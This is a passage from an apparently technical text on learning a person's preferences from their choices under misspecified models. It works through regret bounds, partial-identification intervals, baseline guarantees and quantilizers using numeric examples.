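After the first slip, a tolerance of 0.4 is just enough to bring the true weight back into the set. The program then chooses R, with a weaker guarantee that holds. After the larger mistake, the same tolerance does not help. A tolerance of 4.6 is enough to restore the true weight, but it also admits every weight up to 1, at which Q has a regret of 12 and R a regret of 7.5, so minimax regret selects P again. The program's guarantee now holds, but the person still gets the worst of the three options.

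Limiting the number of mistakes instead of their size has a similar problem. If the program allows for one mistake among the first three choices, it keeps the weights from 1/3 to 1, which exclude the true weight. If it allows for two, it keeps every weight from 0 to 1, so the choices have not narrowed the range at all.

A logit model never rules out a weight because of one bad choice. With $\beta = 1$, someone whose true weight is 0.2 picks (4, 1) over (2, 2) 40 per cent of the time, so that mistake is only weak evidence against the true weight. They pick (5, 0) over (0, 7) only 1 per cent of the time, so that mistake is much stronger evidence against it. Together, the first three choices are about 50 times as probable under a weight of 0.59 as under the true one. Further choices will correct this error if the person's mistakes are independent and follow the logit formula, but will reinforce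 it if the person consistently overvalues $x_1$ when choosing.

Econometricians have also designed sets that can never be empty. The usual method is to relax the restrictions by the smallest amount that lets at least one value satisfy them all. After the person's four choices, the smallest tolerance that works is 0.4, and it leaves a single weight of 0.68, which is further from 0.2 than any weight in the original interval. Kaido and Molinari instead keep the values that bring the model's predictions closest to the observed data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and they call the result a pseudo-true set. In their view, models are only approximations, so researchers often estimate such sets in practice anyway.

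Stoye's 95 per cent interval for a single unknown quantity is easy to calculate when the errors in the two estimated bounds are uncorrelated. The researcher gets a first range by lowering the lower bound and raising the upper bound by 1.64 standard errors each. The second range is an average of the two original bounds, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error of that average. The interval includes everything in either range. Suppose a program uses survey data to estimate a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.6 for $w$, each with a standard error of 0.05. The first range runs from 0.62 to 0.68 and the second from 0.58 to 0.72, so the program reports 0.58 to 0.72.

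This interval can't become empty or extremely short just because the model is wrong, so in that sense it avoids false precision. But it is a compromise between contradictory bounds, and Stoye warns that the compromise may have no clear meaning in that case. A researcher summarising data may accept that, but the interval is a poor choice for a program that relies on worst-case bounds. The empty set was the program's only warning that the model was wrong, and the interval that replaces it still excludes 0.2.

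Guarantees relative to a baseline do not depend on the choice model. For example, Syed and Schapire's guarantee of matching or beating the demonstrator still holds at $w = 0.2$. For a person who now takes R, their lottery between P and Q gives an average of 0.64 more than R but 2.06 less than Q, which the person would want the program to choose if it knew their weight.

The promise is less useful when the person habitually chooses badly. Someone with a weight of 0.2 who mistakenly takes P every day gets 2.4 from it. The program can't rule out $w = 1$, for which P is the best option and any change would be a loss. It therefore copies P, which satisfies the promise but leaves the person 4.8 worse off than they could be.

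A baseline doesn't protect against missing features either. Suppose P causes hidden damage that reduces the true reward by 10. The lottery takes P three times in seven, so the damage lowers its average reward by 4.29 and turns the calculated gain of 0.64 over R into a loss of 3.64. The only policy here that stays safe whatever the program has left out is to copy the person exactly in an unchanged environment, which brings no improvement over the person's own choices.

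Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard a program optimises, and suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks an action at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1 per cent, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In a junction with twenty switches, the top 1 per cent contains about 10,500 settings. If the program overrates a single disastrous setting, a full optimiser will choose it, while a quantilizer will choose it about once in 10,500 attempts. However, the quantilizer usually picks a typical good setting rather than the best one, and its protection weakens as the number of overrated settings grows. With only two switches, a quantilizer choosing from the top half would have two settings to pick from, and would cause the crash half the time.
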